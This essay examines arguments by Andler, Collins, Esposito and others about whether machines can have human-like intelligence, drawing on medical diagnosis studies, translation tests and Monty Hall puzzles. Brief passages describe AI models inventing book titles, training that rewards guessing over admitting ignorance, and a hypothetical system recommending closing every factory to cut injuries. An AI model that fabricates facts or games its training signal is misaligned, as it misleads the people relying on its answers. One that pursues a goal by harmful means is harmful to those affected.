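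People constantly turn situations into problems in this way, and Andler thinks AI is useful only after they have done so. In an interview with the writer Florian Forestier, he considers that an AI specialist might offer to model a situation once told which of its features are relevant. Andler answers that human intelligence has already done the work by then, because intelligence consists in picking out the relevant features. He calls it a category error to think that engineers could give a machine a sense of situations. He credits the distinction between situations and problems partly to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whose seminar on AI he attended at Berkeley in the early 1970s.

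Andler uses the same distinction to explain why common sense has been so hard to give to machines. Part of common sense is a large collection of facts, such as that dropped objects fall, and he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not have those. The other part is the ability to find a workable approach to almost any situation, which he thinks is beyond AI.

A problem comes with a standard for its solutions, so once we have checked an answer there is nothing left to discuss. A situation like the invitation has no such standard, so how well someone deals with it is a matter of judgement. The host's sister might say that she handled it badly, and each could give reasons and perhaps persuade the other, but neither could settle the matter by measuring something. Andler compares such judgements to those we make in ethics and art. They are more than matters of taste, and people often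 agree on them, but further argument is always possible.

Andler therefore treats intelligence as a norm, a standard for judging how well someone's behaviour fits their world, whereas most psychologists treat it as an ability or a set of abilities. *Are artificial intelligence and human intelligence comparable?* (Andler, Amblard and Blangero, 2024) quotes him as calling intelligence a "dense concept", one that both describes and evaluates, like "brave" or "cruel". If he is right, we could study memory, perception and reasoning one by one without finding intelligence in any of them, and engineers could copy each of them without getting closer to intelligence.

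People also change situations by acting in them. The host might phone the aunt and find that the quarrel no longer matters to her. In *AI and Human Intelligence*, a sociologist's review of the book, Huang (2026) compares this with ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday life together as they go along. Harry Collins's sociological argument about machines also starts with what people do together.

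The distinction loosely fits the gap between how well models do on work that a computer can check and on work that people have to judge. But models have improved at both, and much of what people do lies between problems and situations. A judge sentencing a burglar, for instance, must follow rules and establish facts but also weigh things that no rule settles. Andler told Bacaro in *Intervista a Daniel Andler* that he hopes to develop the concept of a situation further than he did in the book.

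The question of who or what can be in a situation needs more work. Boisseau reports that Andler considers it conceptually impossible for a machine to be in one. Yet in Renaissance Numérique's *Artificial intelligence and human intelligence, with Daniel Andler* (2024), Andler describes a situation as something that happens to a conscious human being, then says we cannot decide whether a machine could be conscious. If we cannot decide that, it is hard to see how we could rule out machines being in situations.

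Andler could reply that a situation also requires a living body. He says fear of losing our bodies drives us to develop the intelligence to preserve them, and he told Forestier that a robot's link to its body would lack this vital and emotional side. This resembles Thomas Fuchs's argument about life and feeling. Neither argument implies a limit on how well a machine could act.

### "No perfect ersatz"

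Andler has a second argument, which does not depend on the idea of a situation. He put it briefly in the interview with Renaissance Numérique. With its unstated steps added, it runs:

1. Every substitute fails in some circumstances where the original does not.
2. AI is a substitute for human intelligence.
3. Therefore, AI will fail in some circumstances where human intelligence does not.
4. Anything that literally possessed human intelligence would not fail in those circumstances.
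5. Therefore, AI will not literally possess human intelligence.

Andler calls the first premise "an empirical lesson" and doubts that anyone can find a counterexample. He says automatic systems can land an aircraft but will not replace the captain. People who say that a substitute works better than a human forget the cases in which it would fail completely, because its designers could not foresee everything.

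The game of Go provides good evidence for this. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a program that could normally beat professionals. He slowly surrounded one of its groups of stones, which a human opponent would easily have noticed. The program had seemed better than people in every way that mattered, and researchers found its weakness only after searching for one.

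Still, the premise generalizes from past substitutes, most of which had one fixed job, like the machine tools and autopilots that Andler mentions. They could not learn from a failure or take on a task their designers had not planned for. Current AI systems can do both to some extent, so they may not follow the same pattern. Developers can also train a new version on the failures of the old one. Some failures will probably remain, but they could become too rare to matter much.

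The premise also risks being true by definition. Suppose engineers built a machine that never failed where people succeed. Andler could call it a synthetic intelligence, and so not a counterexample to a rule about substitutes. But then we could not know that a future machine was a substitute until we had seen whether it failed, and the second premise would assume what he wants to prove.

The second premise is reasonable as a description of present systems, because developers build them to do the work rather than to copy the mind. It is much more doubtful as a claim about every possible AI, since someone who tried to reproduce a human brain in detail would be pursuing the synthetic aim. Andler has separate reasons for expecting that attempt to fail, such as the enormous distance he sees between real and artificial biology, but the argument would then rest on those reasons and not on the history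 of substitutes.

Step 4 also needs to be more precise, because people differ. A captain can have human intelligence and still fail in an emergency that another captain would have survived. To show that a machine lacks human intelligence, Andler must show that it fails in ways no normal person would. Models do fail in some of these ways, but such failures have become rarer and harder to describe.

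Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion is compatible with superintelligence, because a substitute can be unlike the original and still do the job better. If human captains mishandled ten of 1,000 in-flight emergencies and an automatic system mishandled only four, passengers would be safer with the system. It would still be an imperfect substitute if any competent captain would have handled those four easily.

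Andler's own book opens with a better illustration. A pregnant dolphin signals to the researcher studying her that the researcher is pregnant too, which the woman did not know. Andler accepts the story only to introduce his subject. But if the story is true, the dolphin recognised something about a person that she had missed herself, and did so without human intelligence, which by Andler's definition only humans can have.

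### Medical diagnosis

Microsoft has compared an AI system, MAI-DxO, with doctors at diagnosing illness. The company published the results in *Science* in October 2026 and summarised them in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. MAI-DxO organises several AI agents into something like a panel of doctors. The agents question the patient, order tests and discuss what the illness might be. The exact figures come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

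| Cases | Number | AI system correct | Physicians correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 304 | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| More typical emergency cases | 325 | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The system got about 51 of the very hard cases wrong. Even if the physicians had got all 51 right, the system would still have been right more than twice as often as they were overall. It could therefore fail on cases that doctors get right and still be much better than these doctors overall.

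The comparison has limits. The physicians were generalists working alone with reference materials, whereas such hard cases normally go to specialists or teams, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out. Physicians' scores also depend heavily on working conditions. In an earlier version of the study, reported in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, physicians had no textbooks, search engines or colleagues to consult and got only 19.9% right. The emergency cases are a fairer test of generalists, and the system was far ahead on those too. But the hospital went on to admit all of these patients, so the cases leave out the many people whom emergency doctors examine and send home.

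Most of the system's ability comes from the language model inside it. GPT-5 alone, with a short instruction, got 78.9% of the very hard cases right. Adding Microsoft's panel raised accuracy by only about four points, though it also cut the estimated cost of a case by about $3,000, from $8,400. A general-purpose model thus accounts for most of the lead over physicians, which is some evidence that surrogates no longer need a separate program for each task.

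These evaluations also pose a less ready-made problem than earlier ones, which often gave a model the whole patient file and asked for a diagnosis. MAI-DxO starts with only the patient's first complaint and has to decide what to ask and which medical tests are worth their cost. It therefore picks out some of the relevant features itself, a task Andler says people must do before a machine can help.

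The simulated cases nevertheless leave out much of a physician's situation. Somebody has already decided that the task is to name the disease. A good doctor might decide that the name hardly matters for a frail 95-year-old who would refuse any treatment that depended on it. Each case also has an answer that the researchers can score, while real patients often go home without a firm diagnosis and come back if they get worse.

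Simulations also have no patient in the room. A doctor may notice that someone is short of breath after crossing the corridor, or glances at their spouse before answering questions about drinking. The doctor may have to calm a frightened person before getting a useful history, persuade them to have an unpleasant test, and tell them what it found. Other patients are usually waiting, and the doctor remains responsible if the diagnosis is wrong. IBTimes UK reports that researchers similarly warned that simulations cannot reproduce the human side of bedside care.

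Tests with real patients have begun to fill some of these gaps. Inc. Russia reports that in an October 2026 *Lancet* study by Google and the Beth Israel medical centre, Google's system, AMIE, took part in urgent-care visits while doctors watched. Microsoft plans to test its own system at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Patients who agree will use it alongside their normal treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

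These studies can show whether the machine keeps its lead with real patients, but not whether it is "in" the situation as the doctor is. That may not matter to a patient who wants the right diagnosis, but it might matter a great deal to one deciding whether to stop treatment.

### Can agents turn situations into problems?

In 2024 Andler told Renaissance Numérique that AI was "incapable of problematizing", meaning it could not start the process of turning a situation into a problem. Since then, developers have built agents that pursue a goal for hours, dividing it into smaller goals as they go.

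An "autonomous" submarine sent to recover an object from a wreck chooses its route and movements, but its operator chose the mission. In their chapter, Andler and Khamassi call this derived autonomy. Some robots have more of it because they also choose intermediate goals. A robot whose final goal is to become unbeatable at chess might decide to recharge its battery and then practise handling the pieces before it plays again, but it cannot decide that it would rather watch others play today.

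Choosing intermediate goals can be essential even for solving a fixed problem. Andler and Khamassi describe robots looking for the way out of a large maze. Their programmer knows the exit is to the north and rewards robots for getting close to it, but the only route first goes a long way south, so the reward discourages robots that are on the right path. Programmers can solve this by also rewarding robots for trying routes that no robot has tried before, which gives them a kind of curiosity. The robots then find solutions the programmer had not thought of.

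Language-model agents now do something similar in messier settings. Suppose a shopkeeper gives an agent access to the accounts, emails and stock records and asks why profits are falling. Without being given a list of relevant features, the agent has to decide what to read, notice that one supplier's deliveries have become unreliable, and form a question it can answer, such as how many sales the shop lost on days when shelves were empty. The ARC-AGI-3 games, which GPT-6 Astra plays fairly well, are a simpler example.

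Andler could say that the shopkeeper had already done the important part by deciding that profits were what mattered. That is true, but a manager asked by the owner to find out why profits are falling also starts with someone else's goal, and we would normally say that the manager was dealing with a situation.

Andler could also say that the manager, unlike the agent, can decide the question is a bad one, perhaps because the owner ought to retire. But an agent can suggest this too. Developers train models to question some requests and refuse others, so Andler might call even a refusal derived. But parents and teachers train children to do the same. To explain why autonomy is original in people and derived in machines, Andler has to say what else people have, and in his introduction to the book he calls true human autonomy a mystery.

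Agents can already "turn a situation into a problem", although not reliably, if that means finding what matters in a mass of untidy information and framing an answerable question. In that sense, Andler's claim that AI could not do it has become false. The claim may still be true if doing it also requires that the outcome matter to the one who asks, because nobody has shown that it matters to any agent.

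Andler and Khamassi also discuss a harder ability: finding new problems worth solving, as scientists and artists do. They suggest that one could test AI systems on it, though they admit the test would be difficult to design. Researchers have since tried something similar, and models were clearly worse than people at choosing and proposing research. This weakness supports Andler's view of present systems better than the claim about problematising does, because people can measure it, which also means developers can work on it.

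### Difference in kind and distance in time

Andler and Khamassi distinguish three meanings of AGI. The weakest comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. It covers information tasks that people can do, that can be set and completed in ordinary language, and whose results can be scored. A stronger meaning is a machine that can do everything human intelligence can do. The strongest is a machine whose intelligence is like ours, which is the old synthetic aim.

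Andler's arguments work best against the strongest meaning. Today's systems come from research that set inner experience aside, they often fail in ways that people don't, and there is no good evidence that anything is at stake for them. Together, these are good reasons to call today's systems surrogates, but weaker reasons to think that every future machine will be one.

The middle meaning matters more for forecasts. In the abstract of a talk at the Collège de France, Andler also rejects the claim in this sense. He calls it an illusion to expect that steady progress on problems will produce a system that could stand in for a person in any cognitive process, because much of human thought does not consist of solving problems. That does not show that a machine would do this other part of the work badly. Andler says we judge how well someone handled a situation by giving reasons, and we could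 judge a machine's advice about the aunt, or its plan for a hospital, in the same way. If people who knew the circumstances regularly preferred the machine's choices to those of wise human advisers, it would be odd to insist that the machine could not do the job.

Andler seems to accept something like this. He told Forestier that AI systems might one day propose complete public policies for complex problems, such as supplying drinking water in an African country. If enough of the proposals seemed good, rightly or wrongly, people might hand over whole areas of government to AI. He considers this a danger to political debate and would rather researchers built obedient assistants. But the danger would exist only if the surrogates were very capable, or at least convincing.

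Andler's other reasons for doubting that AGI is near relied on evidence that is now out of date. In the 2023 talk he said that the field's leading scientists agreed AI would level off without some new insight. The 2025 chapter mentions critics who thought language models had already reached a plateau. It also describes ChatGPT failing an easy question. Told that five shirts take five hours to dry in the sun, ChatGPT said that thirty shirts would take thirty hours. The best models no longer fail such questions, and measured progress did not level off in 2026. Andler's conceptual argument never depended on this evidence, but on its own it gives little reason to expect that AGI is far off.

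Andler and Khamassi do not predict superintelligence, but they say that within a few years or decades we could face AI systems far beyond today's, which they call *surpuissante*, or "overpowering". An overpowering AI would not have to equal human intelligence as a whole. If AI continued on its present course, it could become far more powerful without passing through a human stage, and the result would be a strange intelligence. We would recognise it because it gave us correct answers that we could not have found ourselves, by means we could not understand. AI's recent mathematical discoveries meet the first condition better than the second, since people can study the proofs.

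The two authors agree that research on autonomous robots could bring AGI closer, but one of them thinks AI is unlikely ever to get there, and the chapter makes fairly clear that this is Andler. Both think fears that machines with truly superhuman intelligence will enslave or destroy us are exaggerated.

Andler is therefore more sceptical about what machines can become than about how quickly they will improve. Someone who accepts all of his philosophy has no reason to expect that machines will take longer to diagnose illness or prove theorems better than any human. They do have reason to expect that a machine able to replace the head of a company, without anyone else deciding what the company is for, will arrive later or never.

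## Does machine intelligence depend on human society?

Current AI systems depend on people at every stage, from those who wrote the text the systems learn from to the users who notice wrong answers. The sociologist Harry Collins concludes that the intelligence is in the people, not the machines. Dependence alone cannot establish that, because people also get most of what they know from others. Several failures that Collins expected have largely disappeared, but machines still have difficulty acquiring one kind of knowledge he identified, the kind that groups share by talking and rarely write down.

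### Knowledge that belongs to groups

Andler's surrogate argument is about an individual in a situation, while Collins focuses on the group that taught the individual how to cope. Collins spent 45 years among physicists who detect gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space), and his view of knowledge comes largely from watching scientists learn from one another.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early type of laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This kept one wire short enough to avoid too much inductance, which slows changes in the current. People could copy the arrangement without knowing why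 it worked, and the explanation reached the literature only later.

Collins thinks that all human knowledge belongs to groups in this way. In an interview with Richards, *Artifictional intelligence*, he said that human intelligence is located in society, not in the brain. To recognise a cricket bat, for example, a person needs a society that plays cricket as well as a working brain. Collins also compares a fluent speaker to a thermometer in a liquid, because the language a person speaks is a property of their society, just as the temperature on the thermometer is a property of the liquid.

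People acquire this knowledge through socialisation, which means living in a group and picking up its ways. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) divides the process into three stages. Small children learn to speak and absorb basic moral ideas from their families. School adds written language and some technical ideas, and a university or an apprenticeship adds the language and skills of a specialism. People can learn a surprising amount through conversation. Collins, who is not a physicist, has twice passed as a gravitational-wave physicist when experts questioned him.

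Much of what people learn this way is hard to turn into rules because the right action depends on the setting. A soldier can salute with the same movement every time, but a greeting that is friendly in one place may seem hostile or mad in another. Collins therefore expects a machine that has never been socialised to make mistakes that members of the group would not. It can still be very useful because people correct many of its mistakes without noticing.

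### Calculators and repair

Suppose Collins, who is 69 inches tall, wants to know his height in centimetres. He knows that an inch is 2.54 centimetres and that he has to multiply, so he types the numbers into a pocket calculator, which shows 175.26. But a person's height changes by more than a tenth of a millimetre with every breath, so he tells people he is 175 centimetres tall. An engineer cutting a steel rod of the same length might keep both decimal places.

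A person using a calculator decides what to calculate and how far to round the answer. In *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, Collins (2021) argues that we overlook this work when we say that a calculator is better at arithmetic than we are. He calls this work "repair", and people also do it for each other, as when we use context to understand a mumbled remark.

Collins uses "prosthesis" for a machine that fits into society and does a job a person once did. A calculator is an asymmetrical prosthesis because we repair its output but it cannot repair our input. If he typed 25.4 instead of 2.54 when converting his height from inches to centimetres, the calculator would give a height of more than 17 metres, while a human assistant would ask whether he meant 2.54. A symmetrical prosthesis would repair our mistakes as well as we repair its mistakes. In 2024 Collins used "social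 prosthesis" more strictly, for a machine that could take a person's place in society without anyone noticing the difference.

The distinction is central to his six levels of AI.

| Level | What the machines do |
| --- | --- |
| I | Control things, as a thermostat does |
| II | Do a person's job, provided that people repair their output |
| III | Absorb a human culture and repair other people's language as well as a person would |
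| IV | Do the same by broadly the same mechanism as people |
| V | Form groups that develop human-like cultures of their own |
| VI | Form an alien society that we would not know how to test |

In 2021 Collins placed the best systems near the top of level II and a long way from level III. He said he would be delighted if a machine reached level III, and would say that human intelligence had been simulated. His position is therefore easier to test than one that rules out machine intelligence by definition. He thinks machines would have to reach level V before they might want to dominate us, because they would have to get that aim from a culture.

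Collins's more immediate worry in *Artifictional intelligence* (2018) is "the Surrender", in which people hand over control to stupid computers because they mistake them for clever ones. Timms (2018), in *Computer says*, retells an example from the book in which an airline's system treated "Harry" and "Harold" Collins as different people, so Collins had to buy a new ticket. A clerk could have fixed the mismatch in seconds if the airline had allowed it. Timms instead concludes that computers give people in large organisations more power to rule our lives facelessly, since people wrote the rule that the system applied.

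### The language tests

Repair depends on context, so Collins uses it to test whether a machine has absorbed a culture. In *The editing test for the deep problem of AI*, Collins (1997) proposed giving people and machines short, faulty passages to correct. He thought this would be enough to show whether a computer could learn from its social surroundings as people do. The 2018 book includes this test and several others.

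Translating a sentence can require knowledge that its grammar does not supply. In "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too big", "it" is the trophy, which is masculine in French. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase, which is feminine. Google Translate used the masculine form for both sentences. To choose the right form, a translator has to know that a thing must be smaller than its container.

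Another test is to translate a sentence into a foreign language and back. "I field at short leg" describes a position in cricket. It kept its meaning when translated through Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers often play cricket, but came back from French as "I plant with short leg".

Conversational Leadership's *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers* quotes the book's two main predictions. The first is that a computer would have to be fully embedded in ordinary human society before it could speak a language fluently, pass a severe Turing test and match human intelligence. The second is that step-by-step improvement of current techniques will not fully embed a computer in society.

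By 2020, models were getting about 90% of trophy-and-suitcase problems right, and today's language models handle them routinely. Collins thought the 2020 result came from patching the software, since people get nearly all of these problems right. He had also warned that any example he published would become easier once people discussed it online, so success on the trophy sentence is weak evidence of more general ability.

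Ordinary use is better evidence, because most users' messages are new. AI assistants usually reply sensibly to misspelt, half-finished requests, which requires the kind of repair Collins said machines could not do satisfactorily. Assistants are still worse at repair than people are. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, can solve extremely hard problems but fails at repair when it has difficulty working out what users want.

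The severe Turing test is harder to assess. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which was told to act like a particular kind of person. They took the model for the human 73% of the time. Collins's test would be much more demanding, with skilled judges asking about a wide range of subjects over a long period, so this result does not settle his prediction.

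However, progress in language creates a difficulty for Collins, who regards fluency as the main sign of human-like intelligence. Language models have become fluent without growing up in a family or joining a community. Either fluency requires much less social embedding than he thought, or learning from text counts as embedding, and machines have become partly embedded through improvements to the techniques he said would not be enough. He could reply that the models are not yet fluent by his standard, but they are much closer to it than they were in 2018.

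### Baum's review

Baum (2020) reviewed Collins's book in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Metascience*. He welcomed a sociologist's view of a field that draws mostly on computer science, cognitive science and philosophy, but he found the book poorly connected to current research. Collins wrote little about alternatives to deep learning (the training of large neural networks), and about half of the book's short bibliography was his own work.

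Baum also thought that Collins treated AI too much as a science and too little as something with ethical and social effects. Collins wants AI researchers to behave more like gravitational-wave physicists, who spent five months looking for flaws in their first detection before announcing it. Baum called this bad advice for a field already struggling to pay attention to its social effects. But the two aims seem compatible, since more careful claims about what a system can do would also help the people it affects. Baum's criticism of how Collins treats the Surrender is stronger, because psychologists have long studied excessive deference to computers as "automation bias" and Collins discusses none of their work.

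Baum's most important doubt is about embedding. About a decade earlier, he and two colleagues had asked experts on artificial general intelligence whether it would need a physical robot, a virtual body or only a text or voice connection. Most thought a text or voice connection would probably be enough. Baum suspected they were right, but said the question was difficult to resolve at the time. Models that learned mainly from text have since become fluent, which supports his view.

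Baum agreed with Collins that deep learning was probably incapable of mastering language, because a system that used only patterns in text had no conception of grammar, let alone of a subject like cricket. Networks trained on text have since learned a good deal of grammar. This counts against both writers' view of what patterns can teach a machine, though it leaves open whether a machine can learn everything from them.

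### Language models without a childhood

In his 2024 paper, Collins acknowledges that language models come much closer to human socialisation than earlier AI did. Programmers used to write rules by hand, which went out of date as society changed. Language models learn from what people have written, so they can pick up new usage. But Collins argues that they miss primary socialisation, which takes place in the family, and begin partway through the school stage.

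Collins uses this to explain why models make things up. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, another did not exist as far as he could tell, and two were altered versions of other people's books. He speculates that babies begin to learn what truth is when adults name things consistently. If a parent called the same object a rattle on Monday, a dog on Tuesday and father on Wednesday, the child would never learn to name anything. In his view, this early experience of a stable world is the start of moral understanding, because learning a language involves learning to tell the truth.

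A model, by contrast, learns from the internet, where true and false statements are equally fluent. Developers then have people correct its behaviour, which Collins calls "retrospective socialisation". He compares the developers to surrogate parents who arrive late, and expects their corrections to leave gaps.

Collins imagines a newborn baby who can miraculously read and whose only contact with the world is the internet, to show that consciousness is not what the models lack. The baby would be conscious but, he argues, would still form no stable picture of the world. The example usefully separates his argument from those of philosophers such as Thomas Fuchs, but it is less convincing as a prediction, because a reader who could compare millions of sources might notice which ones agree, make accurate forecasts and correct their mistakes.

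In April 2025, Collins and Thorne found that every model on a large panel correctly denied that vaccines cause autism, despite the amount of false material online. They could not tell how much the correct answers were due to the balance of the training text and how much to corrections by developers. Invented book titles may also have a simpler explanation. If training rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones no more than silence, models do better by guessing than by not answering. The same is true of many school exams, in which many well-brought-up students also guess.

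A referee told Collins that his paper was out of date because a newer ChatGPT had not repeated the mistakes about his books. Collins answered that developers could have fixed the book titles simply by checking them against a list, and asked what mechanism had removed the wider problem. His question is fair, especially since companies keep many of their methods secret. He also accepted that models might one day receive a real primary socialisation if they could understand speech and recognise objects well enough for a family to bring them up.

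*More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts the models' faults into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to the models' sources of information. Three kinds are failures of reflexivity, which includes judging the limits of one's own expertise. Four arise in dealings with people, and six are simple technical mistakes.

### A puzzle about goats

Collins and Thorne argue that many apparent gains in machine reasoning are really changes in what people have written. Their main evidence comes from the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a television game show. A contestant is told that one of three boxes hides a car and the other two hide goats, and chooses a box. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. The first box has a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, so the remaining box has a two-in-three chance, and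 the contestant should switch.

In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT the Monty Hall problem but said the doors were made of glass. The contestant could have seen the car, yet ChatGPT still advised switching. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suggest that the models had learned from discussions of Fraser's example, or that developers had corrected them.

To test the idea, they invented a version of the game played by survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models they tested gave the answer "switch". The ten people whose answers they counted all considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants a goat should keep the first box, which has a two-in-three chance of containing one, or ask for the open box, which is known to contain one.

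The comparison was not quite fair. Collins and Thorne first explained the ordinary puzzle and its solution to the human participants, who then had good reason to look for a catch when they heard the same puzzle with an apocalypse added. The models got no such introduction. Collins and Thorne also discarded four of the 14 human replies, including a bare "yes" and an unexplained "no", which may have come from people who had not thought about goats.

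They predicted that models would solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of people discussing their paper. If that happens, they will credit the discussion and others will credit improved reasoning, so solving it would not show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would need to keep inventing puzzles, keep them private and see whether each new generation of models does better on the first attempt.

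Collins himself found a result that his account does not easily explain. He gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with ordinary doors, in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes and left a trail. ChatGPT answered perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". More recent tests are even harder to reconcile with their claim that models fail at questions that have not appeared in writing before. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems and did fairly well at unfamiliar games without instructions.

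Collins and Thorne do allow for machines in what they call "hypernormal science", where researchers agree so fully on methods that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology. Much of physics and mathematics may also fit the description once someone has posed the problem, in which case the exception covers a large part of research.

Their argument is stronger when applied to judging which ideas deserve attention. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One reader said it was professionally done, but they all chose not to study it further. Some had never heard of the author or the journal. Others recognised the style of a tired attack on relativity, though two mentioned the danger of ignoring an unknown Einstein. Physicists learn to make such judgements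 through years of unrecorded conversation. If this knowledge matters, we would expect models to get weak results at judging and proposing research, as they do, although these results could have other causes, such as the difficulty of rewarding good taste in training.

### Technologies for using other people's knowledge

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They think it is a mistake to compare the models with individual minds. Like print, a large model gives people access to what others have written. It also reorganises that material, as markets and bureaucracies reorganise what people know about goods or citizens.

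The price of flour, for example, condenses the knowledge of thousands of farmers and traders into one number. If a drought ruins the wheat harvest, flour becomes more expensive, and a baker uses less of it without needing to know about the drought. In a later essay, *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell takes this idea from Herbert Simon, who saw markets and organisations as ways of processing more information than any person could. Language models similarly condense written culture, so a user can get a usable summary of a thousand books without knowing who wrote them.

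Farrell also quotes Shalizi's 2010 argument that the singularity has already happened, and that it was the industrial revolution. It brought unpredictable technological growth, upended people's lives, and created vast impersonal systems that nobody fully controls. Farrell thinks this transformation is still going on and that AI is its latest stage. He therefore cares less about when machines will surpass people than about how they will change the way people deal with each other.

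Comparing models to social technologies such as prices explains well why models can be powerful without resembling anyone's mind. It is less good at explaining what agents do, because an agent can detect that its first plan has failed and write a program to test another, which a price can't do. The comparison also doesn't imply an upper limit on ability. A social technology that did the work of a large research institute by itself would meet some definitions of superintelligence.

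The sociologist Elena Esposito proposes replacing the idea of artificial intelligence with artificial communication. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that algorithms have succeeded because programmers stopped trying to imitate human thought. Machine translation, for instance, improved when programmers gave up teaching computers grammar and let them look for patterns in texts that people had already translated.

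Esposito argues that an algorithm can take part in communication without understanding anything, provided that its contribution helps a person produce useful information. She draws on the theory of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in which each participant uses what the other says to produce thoughts of their own. Readers of her article, for example, will not think exactly what she thought when writing it, and they do not need to. She prefers this theory to the usual view that communication succeeds when a listener ends up with some of the speaker's thoughts, which would make it impossible to communicate with a machine that has no thoughts.

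This describes well how a vague or mediocre answer can still help someone think, but it fits a correct calculation less well. When GPT-6 Astra found mistakes in specialists' physics solutions, a person had to read the result to learn from it, but the reader did not make it correct. Esposito can still deny that the model understood the physics. She would then need to explain what understanding adds when the work is right, or give separate evidence that the model lacked it.

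She also concludes that fears of machines rebelling are groundless, because machines have no desires. Yet she warns that a system asked to reduce workplace injuries might recommend closing every factory. A system that could act on such a plan would be dangerous even if it had no desires.

### Who helps to make one answer?

Consider a tenant who asks an AI assistant whether a landlord can keep her deposit because the floor is scuffed.

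| People | What they contribute |
| --- | --- |
| Authors of the training text | Laws, court reports, legal guides and other tenants' complaints |
| Data workers and raters | Labels for abusive text, examples of good replies, and rankings that favour clear advice |
| The tenant, when she asks | The country, the length of the tenancy, and the decision that the deposit is worth a dispute |
| The tenant, when she checks | Noticing that the reply cites another country's law, and deciding whether to act on it |

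Esposito identifies three of the ways people contribute to machine intelligence: they produce the data, tune the system, and give the feedback that directs it. Collins's idea of repair adds the work users do before and after the machine answers. Most of the people who wrote the text in the data never meant to help build an AI system, and the tenant probably does not think of her question as part of the work.

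Data workers are the least visible. Collins quotes the computer scientist Alan Blackwell, who wrote in 2015 that thousands of people earned pennies for labelling the examples used to train image-recognition systems, and concluded that "the performance appears human because it is human". In 2023 *TIME* reported that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to an outsourcing firm in Kenya, where workers labelled violent and abusive material for less than $2 an hour. In 2022 OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write and rank replies used to train a model to follow instructions, so the judgements of a small group can shape the answers that millions of people receive.

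Developers have since replaced some of this labour with automatic checks and with training data that other models generate. They still need people to decide what counts as a good answer when no program can check it, and the models that generate training data were trained on human writing. Each answer can require much less new human work even if the models still depend on what people wrote earlier.

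A machine's need for users to frame questions and catch mistakes is better evidence of what it cannot yet do than its reliance on past authors is. Relying on past authors for knowledge is compatible with working independently, just as a surgeon who learned everything from her teachers may no longer need them. We can measure a machine's need for users by how often its work succeeds without their help.

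### Does dependence rule out intelligence?

Collins and Thorne conclude that "the intelligence is in the humans not the LLMs" (large language models). But in Collins's view, a person's intelligence also comes from society. He says children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities, and his thermometer stands for people as well as machines. If depending on inherited knowledge ruled out intelligence, no person would be intelligent either.

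The argument therefore needs some further difference between people and machines. Collins and Thorne say that models improve by absorbing what people have written, but they decline to discuss whether human understanding might improve in the same way. They would have to answer that question to reach their conclusion.

Elsewhere, Collins proposes that people, unlike machines, are members of the groups they learn from. They grow up in families, join conversations that outsiders cannot hear, correct other people's mistakes and help to change what the group believes. This is the most useful of the proposed differences because it leads to predictions. Machines should do worst where knowledge is new, local and mostly spoken, and they should improve if people include them in these conversations.

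For Farrell and his co-authors, the important difference is between creating knowledge and reorganising what others have created. A library catalogue clearly does the latter, but the distinction is hard to apply to a system that combines known methods to prove a new theorem, since human mathematicians do much the same. Their view therefore depends heavily on how far machines can go beyond their human sources.

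Esposito thinks people have understanding and algorithms lack it, which she infers from the fact that algorithms work by finding patterns in data. But we can't tell from this what a network has built out of those patterns. The network that learned Othello from lists of moves, for example, had built something like a model of the board. Baum, who is also sceptical about deep learning, puts the point more carefully. He thinks it matters how a system represents a concept, not whether it is aware of the concept.

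The need to belong to a group of experts may also be less of a barrier than Collins expected. He and Thorne think developers may soon be able to place a model in such a group and let it learn from the members' talk. They see two obstacles. The model would lack the general apprenticeship that physicists complete before they specialise, and it would need protection from bad sources, which scientists have because they control who joins their groups. These obstacles are serious but don't seem permanent. A company could let an agent attend its meetings for a year, and a laboratory could choose which conversations its agent hears.

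If that worked, machines would have an advantage that no human apprentice has. Collins needed decades to learn how one community of physicists thinks. Copies of a single model could be used in a thousand laboratories at once and, if developers found a way to combine what the copies learned, each copy could draw on the unwritten knowledge of every laboratory. The laboratories would have to agree to share that knowledge, and many would have good reasons to refuse.

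## Can machines go beyond the people they learned from?

Machines have already gone beyond the people they learned from in mathematics. During 2026, AI systems proved theorems that had defeated generations of mathematicians, including the Riemann hypothesis. Training by reward made this possible because it favours whatever works, even if no person has ever done it. There is much less evidence that machines can go beyond people in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly and easily.

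### Imitation and reward

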